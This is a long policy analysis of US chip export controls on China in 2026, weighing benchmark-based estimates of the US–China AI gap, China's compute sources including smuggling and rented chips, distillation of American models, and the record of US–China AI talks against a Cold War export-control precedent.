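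The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. Using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, so its odds of solving a given problem were about 14 times as good. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only two months.

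The choice of tests explains most of that disagreement. V4 Pro solved 97% of one set of competition mathematics problems, against GPT-5.5's 100%. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. A developer can train towards a public test, on purpose or not, but not towards one it has never seen. CAISI had also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance. DeepSeek's optimism is normal, however. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 pairs of scores and found that developers' own figures ran about five percentage points above independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

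Other evaluators use similar methods. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3. The newsletter post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates a preliminary score for it on Epoch AI's index. The post also uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that gives more weight to short coding and agent tasks.

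| Models tested | Evaluator | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 |
| V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, hacking only | UK AISI | 4 to 7 |
| Best open-weights models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 on average |
| Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3, on Artificial Analysis's index | scaling01 | About 1.5 |

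The British figures are the best evidence that the gap has narrowed, because the same evaluator had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The other rows compare different models on different tests, so the fall from 8 months to 4 or 5 may partly come from measuring the gap differently.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026 and said it had "effectively closed". Yet *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's analysts put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, which they treated as a record low. SPAR's estimates for March ranged from 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the metric. These percentages are a poor measure of a buffer, which is a length of time.

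### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3, and anyone can download it. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described awe among developers and alarm in Washington. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the gap between Chinese and US AI might shrink to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

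Estimates of the lead from people close to the industry differed by a factor of about four. The Chinese news site Guancha, relaying Bloomberg, reported that an unnamed Anthropic executive put the company's lead at 6 to 12 months that week. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the model-ranking site Arena, said that Chinese open models used to be 6 to 9 months behind and might now be only 2 or 3.

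K3's results were uneven. It came first in a ranking of web-page coding based on people's preferences, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, according to The Decoder. Some American models solve close to 90%. The British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never ran code of its choosing, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. Moonshot admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience", according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

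So K3 had caught up in some kinds of coding but not in general. The table also shows only how long ago American models were as good as K3, while a country planning to slow down needs to know how long China would take to match what American companies have now. Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 projected that the fastest Chinese developers would match it around the end of December, nearly nine months later. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of the model since 24 February, which would add six weeks. The usable lead may therefore be about twice the gap between public models, though the projection is uncertain and a lead inside a company improves safety only if the company uses it for that purpose.

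Chinese developers have kept improving their models. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a proprietary American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). But the best closed models had also improved, and K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind them on Artificial Analysis's index.

### How much compute China has

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak calculations per second by the Nvidia H100's. In the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip that Chinese companies could use.

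| Source of chips | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access to data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague independently reached nearly the same total by working backwards from what it takes to train and run China's models. The total is still rough, especially for remote access. It also measures only peak speed, so it undervalues the H20, which is better at running finished models than at training them.

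Amodei's prediction about chips has held up fairly well when measured by computing power rather than the number of chips. China legally bought about 1.9 million Nvidia chips, but most were H20s, and together they come to about 440,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. With a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, that averages 2.8 million each, as much as all of China can access by every route. Epoch AI reports that shipments of Google's own chips came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

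Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The gap between the largest sites is even wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

Chinese factories are not closing the gap. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and that Nvidia's H200 shipments to China had stalled. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year, and that its best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that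 sits beside the processor. Without foreign supplies of it, Huawei's output could drop to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still put its output at 4% and then 2% of Nvidia's, the figures Anthropic uses.

Huawei's share is falling largely because Nvidia is growing, and no analyst thinks Huawei's own output is shrinking. But Huawei's chips are also harder to use. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek delayed training one of its models because it tried to use Huawei chips, and that it ran most of its service on Western ones. This is strong evidence that the equipment controls hurt, because a company that could get what it needed at home wouldn't depend on foreign hardware.

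### What gets through

Smuggling and remote access make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk is least sure of its figure for remote access, but smuggling is also hard to measure because everyone involved tries to hide it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. One starts with indictments and news investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch discounts this figure for false or failed cases, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators notice perhaps a quarter of smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by each dealer's likely sales, which gives about 700,000. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

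The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it looks, because both rely on journalists' reports and may count some of the same chips. Customs records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may explain the difference. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three likely routes, including direct acquisition by Chinese universities and research institutes.

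Amodei claimed that smugglers might hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He seems to have underestimated them. The largest case, in which prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro, involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents worth $2.5 billion, or roughly $17,700 each. At that price, Epoch AI's median estimate comes to $11.7 billion, although the smugglers took two years to move that much. They probably moved fewer than a million chips, the number Amodei thought might be physically difficult.

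Until the Commerce Department closed the loophole in November 2026, American law restricted the sale of chips but mostly not their remote use, so Chinese companies could rent chips abroad without hiding it. Anthropic, citing the Financial Times, wrote that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. Renting chips abroad was the largest single source of compute in ChinaTalk's table, and better enforcement would have done little to stop it because the rules mostly allowed it.

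### Distillation

Chip controls do not directly restrict distillation, because only text crosses the border. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, and can also have the stronger model grade its model's attempts. The answers save the developer much of the experimentation, and therefore chip use, needed to find out what good training data looks like.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot. It said it identified the companies by matching internet addresses, request details and shared infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check this because the records are Anthropic's own.

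The count reflects how hard the companies tried, but not how much they gained. If an exchange averaged 2,000 fragments of text, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion fragments, which is tiny next to the trillions a developer uses in the first stage of training. But later stages, which teach a model to write code and use tools, need much less data, so 32 billion fragments could make a real difference there.

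Kimi K3's results offer a weak test of how much a model can gain by copying American ones. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible explanation for K3's poor hacking scores. That makes sense, because American models refuse many hacking requests and so give a copier less to learn from. By the same reasoning, K3 should be strong wherever American models answer freely, but it does badly on the hardest mathematics questions, which they do answer freely. Copying probably explains some of K3's strengths, but it can't replace whatever makes American models good at research mathematics.

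DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes how Washington repeated the accusation after K3 came out. But distillation is probably one factor among several. scaling01 thinks at least some of the progress of Chinese models comes from it, but that nobody knows exactly how much. Chinese scores on Artificial Analysis's index have risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025. Distillation could explain that, but so could the fact that following is easier than leading, or that developers train for well-known tests.

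Anthropic points out that distillation also takes compute, so chips still matter. But it probably takes much less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

### What a narrow gap can show

A gap of four to eight months is compatible with controls that don't work and with controls that work but leak. Nobody can observe what China would have built with all the American chips it wanted. A simple calculation gives some idea. If both countries use the same methods and spend the same share of their compute on training, then

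lag in years = log(US compute ÷ Chinese compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Epoch AI's estimates of fivefold yearly growth in training compute and threefold gains from better algorithms make that growth about fifteenfold.

| US compute compared with China's | Predicted lag |
|---|---|
| 3 times (an invented case with much looser controls) | 5 months |
| 7 times (Epoch AI's shares by location) | 9 months |
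| 11 times (a study cited by Anthropic, if Washington tightens the controls) | 11 months |
| 15 times | 12 months |
| 225 times | 24 months |

The second row is close to the eight months that CAISI measured, which mildly supports the view that chips govern the gap. On these assumptions, today's controls might be worth about four months compared with much looser ones. But the table gives little support for the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for. Even with the elevenfold advantage it cites, the predicted lag is just under a year, and two years would take an advantage that nobody expects. A lead that long would also require American companies to keep their methods and their models' answers from reaching China.

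Critics of the controls can point out that America's advantage in chips grew while its advantage in models shrank, the opposite of what one would expect from Amodei's argument. They can add that leaks are part of the policy, and that defenders who say the controls would work if Washington enforced them are describing a policy the country has not had in the four years since the first controls. This argument is hard to answer because it doesn't depend on any single benchmark.

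Defenders of the controls can reply that China has stayed close largely by using American chips and American models. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without imported equipment and memory, rented American chips, and capabilities stolen from American companies. That is probably too strong, given how good Chinese engineers are, but about two thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's table comes from foreign chips. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese companies have little reason to make this up, since it supports the case for the controls.

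Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries had equally good and efficient models, the one with seven times the compute could run seven times as many copies, whether for customers' tasks, cyber defence or AI research. The "country of geniuses" that Amodei worries about is a large number of copies, so on his view two countries with equal benchmark scores would not be equally powerful if one could run far more copies. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, which partly reflects their smaller capacity to serve customers. But the number of copies matters less for some dangers, since even one downloaded copy of a model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous.

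The most useful missing evidence is how much compute each leading Chinese model took to train, and on which chips. If the best models were trained mainly on Huawei chips and legally purchased ones, stopping smuggling and rentals would change little, and the critics would be mostly right. If they were trained mainly on smuggled or rented American chips, the American lead should grow once those routes close. Developers rarely publish these details, and a company using banned chips has a strong reason to hide them.

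The November rule on rented chips provides a partial test. ChinaTalk estimated that remote access supplied about 36% of China's compute. By the formula above, losing all of it would add only two months to the lag. Evaluators would need to score several Chinese releases on private tests to distinguish a two-month change from the lag's ordinary swings between 4 and 14 months.

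## Have the controls hurt the chances of agreement?

Coordination advocates who oppose the controls expect each tightening to make Beijing less willing to talk about AI. Supporters such as Chris McGuire expect Beijing to become more willing as it falls behind. Meetings between the two governments since 2022 provide some evidence on these predictions, but there have been too few to settle the matter. Beijing has repeatedly complained about the chip controls but has kept talking, and the talks have produced nothing that would slow AI in either country.

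### Controls and talks side by side

The table puts the main changes in the chip rules next to the meetings at which the two governments discussed AI.

| Date | Chip controls | Contact on AI | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Washington tightens the 2022 rules | Biden and Xi meet near San Francisco a month later | A decision to hold talks on AI |
| May 2024 | No major change | Officials meet in Geneva | No joint document |
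| November–December 2024 | Washington tightens again about two weeks after the meeting | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Both affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| April–December 2025 | Washington bans the H20, allows it again, then allows the H200 | The AI dialogue lapses | Nothing |
| May 2026 | H200 sales remain legal under licence | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | A decision to restart talks |
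| September 2026 | No major change | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts remote access three days before the meeting | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | A Chinese pledge of more cooperation on AI |

The timing of US–China AI talks does not fit the claim that tighter controls drove Beijing away, because the worst results did not follow the tightest controls. The decision to hold the first talks came a month after a major tightening, and the longest period without talks continued through two easings.

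Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) dates that silence to the start of Trump's second term, after which nobody scheduled the planned second round. The article is sharply critical of American chip policy, so its writers had good reason to blame the controls if they thought the controls were responsible. Still, Trump took office only seven weeks after the December 2024 tightening, so the timing alone can't separate the effect of the controls from that of the change in administration.

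The talks seem to have revived in 2026 for reasons other than chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's forum on the Beijing summit, partly credits Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview that April. Chinese officials first treated the model as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Then they began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this gave Beijing a real interest in rules on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

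Both camps can cite this episode as support. It fits Amodei's old view that evidence of danger would bring the governments together. It also fits the view that Beijing negotiates when it is behind, as Bessent argued in May when he said China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was in the lead. But on Lee's account, Beijing wanted protection from American tools, and it could want that without being any readier to limit its own.

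### What the meetings put in writing

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is probably the most important sentence the two governments have agreed on. It is narrow and has no means of verification, and neither side had to give up anything it was known to be planning. The Beijing summit produced less. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody signed anything on AI, and that by September Nvidia had still not shipped the chips Washington had licensed.

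The September summit went better. Xinhua's list of the results, in People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts the AI dialogue and the incident channel seventh and does not mention chips. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

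Two months later, the channel was still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents a government should report, or what the other should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, while China's summary mentioned only risks and benefits.

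The day after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the claim rests on one American official's description of a conversation.

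### Complaint or condition

Beijing has mostly objected to the chip controls while continuing to negotiate, rather than refusing to negotiate until they are lifted. According to McGuire, Chinese diplomats used the 2024 Geneva meeting to complain about the controls. Xi still agreed to the nuclear statement six months later.

Beijing is willing to break off talks over a grievance. In July 2024, between the Geneva and Lima meetings, it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington over US weapons sales to Taiwan. The chip controls had by then been in force for almost two years, and Beijing had not suspended the AI dialogue over them. This is some of the best evidence that it considers the controls a lesser grievance, or at least that it doesn't see AI talks as a favour to withhold.

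In September 2026, China joined talks on AI even though the American side kept chips off the agenda. The two delegations met in New York during trade talks led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. The Chinese officials who handle AI risk therefore also handle the chip dispute, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stall the AI talks even if nobody intends it to. Washington contributed to this overlap, since Bessent speaks for it on both trade and AI.

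The hardest test of whether the controls hurt the chances of agreement came on 16 November, when the Commerce Department tightened them three days before Trump was to meet Xi. Data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide large volumes of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which Washington considers likely smuggling routes.

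China's foreign ministry called this "typical economic coercion", in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In these statements, neither ministry mentioned the AI dialogue or threatened to leave it.

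Two days later Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that it regards Trump as its best hope of doing so. That partly supports McGuire, because pressure did bring Beijing into talks. But Beijing came to discuss the pressure itself, and nothing in the accounts of Shenzhen suggests that it offered to limit AI in exchange for relief.

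### The chips Beijing did not take

If the controls have spoiled the atmosphere for an agreement, easing them should improve it. The H200 provides a rough test, and the result weakens the case for starting with a concession. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved purchases by about ten Chinese companies of up to 75,000 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in total, but Beijing held up the deliveries. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so that many chips would have increased the compute available to China, as estimated by ChinaTalk, by more than a quarter.

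Lee says earlier openings were also "effectively dead on arrival" because Chinese officials disagreed about whether buying American chips would deepen China's dependence. Another DigiChina contributor, Aidan Powers-Riggs, adds that Nvidia's chips also tie China to Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. Given these worries, the Chinese government will not be very grateful for permission to buy the chips.

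Fudan's writers put more of the blame on Washington's terms. The US government would take part of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which Chinese officials feared would allow tampering. Trump said that China had chosen not to buy, and the writers accuse American officials of "mistaking effect for cause". Their complaint is fair. Washington never offered chips without such conditions or in return for anything on AI safety, so the H200 episode is little evidence of how Beijing would respond to a real proposal.

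The same article calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks about AI. It predicts that China will discuss AI safety while the controls stay in place, but won't accept conditional licences as a substitute for fair market access. The controls would more plausibly do harm through distrust than by causing a boycott of the talks. Chinese officials may keep attending and agree to hotlines, but doubt American motives too much to accept a limit that requires them to give something up. China's government has not yet had to decide on such a limit, so the record can't confirm this.

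### Retaliation

China's retaliation has hit American industry rather than the AI talks. The clearest case of Beijing responding directly to a chip measure came in December 2024. The day after Washington extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted about 140 more organisations, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in chips, optics and ammunition.

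Other cases have several causes. The Cairo Review article treats China's limits on rare earths as part of its response to American controls, but the licensing rules of April 2025 came two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. China issued much broader rules in October 2025, ten days after the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed firms. When Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of that month, each side suspended its new rule for a year. Retaliation had won Beijing a concession on export controls that its earlier complaints had not.

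In August 2026 China placed six American organisations on its countermeasure list, tightened controls on drone exports to the United States and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) lists the American measures that provoked this, which included limits on telecoms, routers, drones and robots but none on chips. So the two countries would have plenty to retaliate over even without chip controls.

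Minerals remain a bargaining tool. The Beijing summit produced no specific agreement on rare earths, only an American statement that China would address concerns about shortages (Financial News, 2026). *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that Washington was still pressing Beijing on supply in September. The Shenzhen summit brought no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

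Paul Triolo, who wrote the Cairo Review article, told DigiChina that each country's controls now invite retaliation without giving either one stable leverage. If he is right, tighter chip controls might not give Washington the bargaining power McGuire hopes for, because Beijing can threaten something American factories need just as much. Triolo made a stronger claim in 2025, when he wrote that American policy had blocked progress towards an international safety regime and would continue to. That claim has held up less well. The regime still doesn't exist, but a year later the two governments had agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with most of the controls still in force.

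### What analysts thought possible in September

Three days after Amodei called for pacing, Leicht and Singer (2026) set out the obstacles to it in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. Anton Leicht thought the industry would first have to agree on whether pacing means limiting what models can do or how much compute goes into developing new ones. Then someone would have to check compliance. Finally, the US government would have to want pacing, protect companies from antitrust law, bind those that refuse, and extend the arrangement to other countries. He noted that Trump wasn't interested and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

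Chip controls are not on this list, and most of it concerns Washington. If Leicht is right, the United States could lift every control and still have no pacing agreement to offer China. That would weaken the charge that the controls are blocking an agreement. It would also mean that any leverage from the controls is going unused.

Scott Singer, the other contributor, attributed Beijing's rejection of pacing partly to its fierce opposition to American containment. But he thought its position might change as Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. He also warned that the science of verification is young, and that it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

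Others had more modest hopes, and none of them expected a limit on AI development soon. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he thought distrust could hinder even those. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips and might build some trust. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest between Trump and Xi that year, but thought it would not change America's choice to compete.

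### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to coordinate a similar ban on selling strategic technology to the Soviet bloc. Its lists covered weapons, nuclear materials and civilian goods with military uses, including advanced computers and machine tools.

The embargo lasted through every major arms control treaty of the Cold War. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and produced agreements in 1972 and 1979, though the US Senate never ratified the second. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites.

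In 1987, Americans learned that Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union equipment that could help make submarine propellers quieter. Congress was furious, and the allies tightened enforcement, but Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev still signed the INF Treaty that December. Similarly, the Shenzhen meeting went ahead in November 2026 after Nvidia's Megaspeed scandal, although it produced no treaty.

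The Soviet Union also kept its trade grievances separate from arms control. In January 1975 it rejected a trade agreement with the United States because Congress had tied normal tariffs to freer emigration, but the SALT negotiations continued. The Senate shelved the second SALT treaty in 1980 over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan rather than trade.

This history shows that agreement is possible under a technology embargo, though nobody knows whether the treaties would have come sooner without it. CoCom also differed from chip controls in an important way. It made Soviet industry less advanced, but the Soviet Union could still build its own warheads and missiles, which were what the treaties limited. Chip controls restrict the main input to AI development, which is what a pacing agreement would limit. A closer Cold War parallel would have been the United States denying Moscow uranium while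 asking it to sign a treaty on warheads, and Moscow would surely have linked the two.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union traded little, so Moscow had few ways to retaliate economically, whereas China supplies minerals that American factories need. Satellites could count missile silos, but nobody has yet shown that inspectors can reliably check how a data centre uses its chips. The first SALT agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, after the two arsenals had become roughly equal. Amodei thinks a dangerous swarm of AI agents may be possible within a year, and China is still behind in AI.

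### How much a few meetings can prove

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the summit record should change a reader's view. Suppose a summit normally has an 80% chance of producing some new step on AI, and a recent tightening of controls either leaves that chance unchanged or halves it to 40%. Two of the summits in the table, San Francisco and Shenzhen, came soon after a tightening, and both produced at least a slight step. The chance of two successes is 64% (0.8 × 0.8) if tightening does no harm and 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if it halves the chance. The record is therefore four times as likely if tightening does no harm, so a reader who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of harm at 20%.

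That conclusion covers only small steps, such as hotlines and promises of further talks, and it depends on counting Shenzhen as a success. There have been no serious attempts to negotiate a binding limit on AI, and so no agreements, as both camps would have predicted. Washington also chooses when to tighten controls, and it may do so when relations are strong enough to withstand it, which would make tightening look safer than it is.

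The effect of the chip rules is hard to separate from other causes. The change of president in 2025, the tariffs, Taiwan, Mythos and Trump's wish for good relations with Xi all affected the meetings too. The November rule came out of both a dispute between Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the scandal over which Jensen Huang had just lost his job at Nvidia, according to CNN's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). China may see such a rule as a product of Washington's quarrels rather than settled policy, and could react differently to a ban passed by Congress.

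Such a ban may be weeks away. If Congress passes the chip bills and Chinese officials still attend the next AI dialogue and help make the incident channel work, critics should drop the claim that tighter controls end cooperation. They should concede more if Beijing accepts a serious constraint, such as foreign inspectors or a cap on training runs, while the controls are tight.

Supporters should change their minds if Beijing cancels an AI meeting and gives chips as the reason, or if it offers in a negotiation to accept a limit on AI in exchange for looser controls and Washington refuses. They also need evidence for their own prediction that pressure will make China more willing to slow down. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) described Beijing in May as hoping to forestall new export controls, but so far this concern has led it to seek a trade truce. If the American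 lead widens over the next year and Beijing offers nothing more on AI than it did in September, McGuire's "maximum pressure" will have left China with fewer chips but no more willing to slow down.

A serious accident with a Chinese model would be more informative than either, because the controls would be the same before and after it. If Beijing then proposed limits, as Singer thinks it might, the main obstacle would have been lack of fear. If Chinese officials saw the danger in their own laboratories and still refused limits because they believed Washington would use them to keep China behind, that would be the critics' strongest evidence yet.
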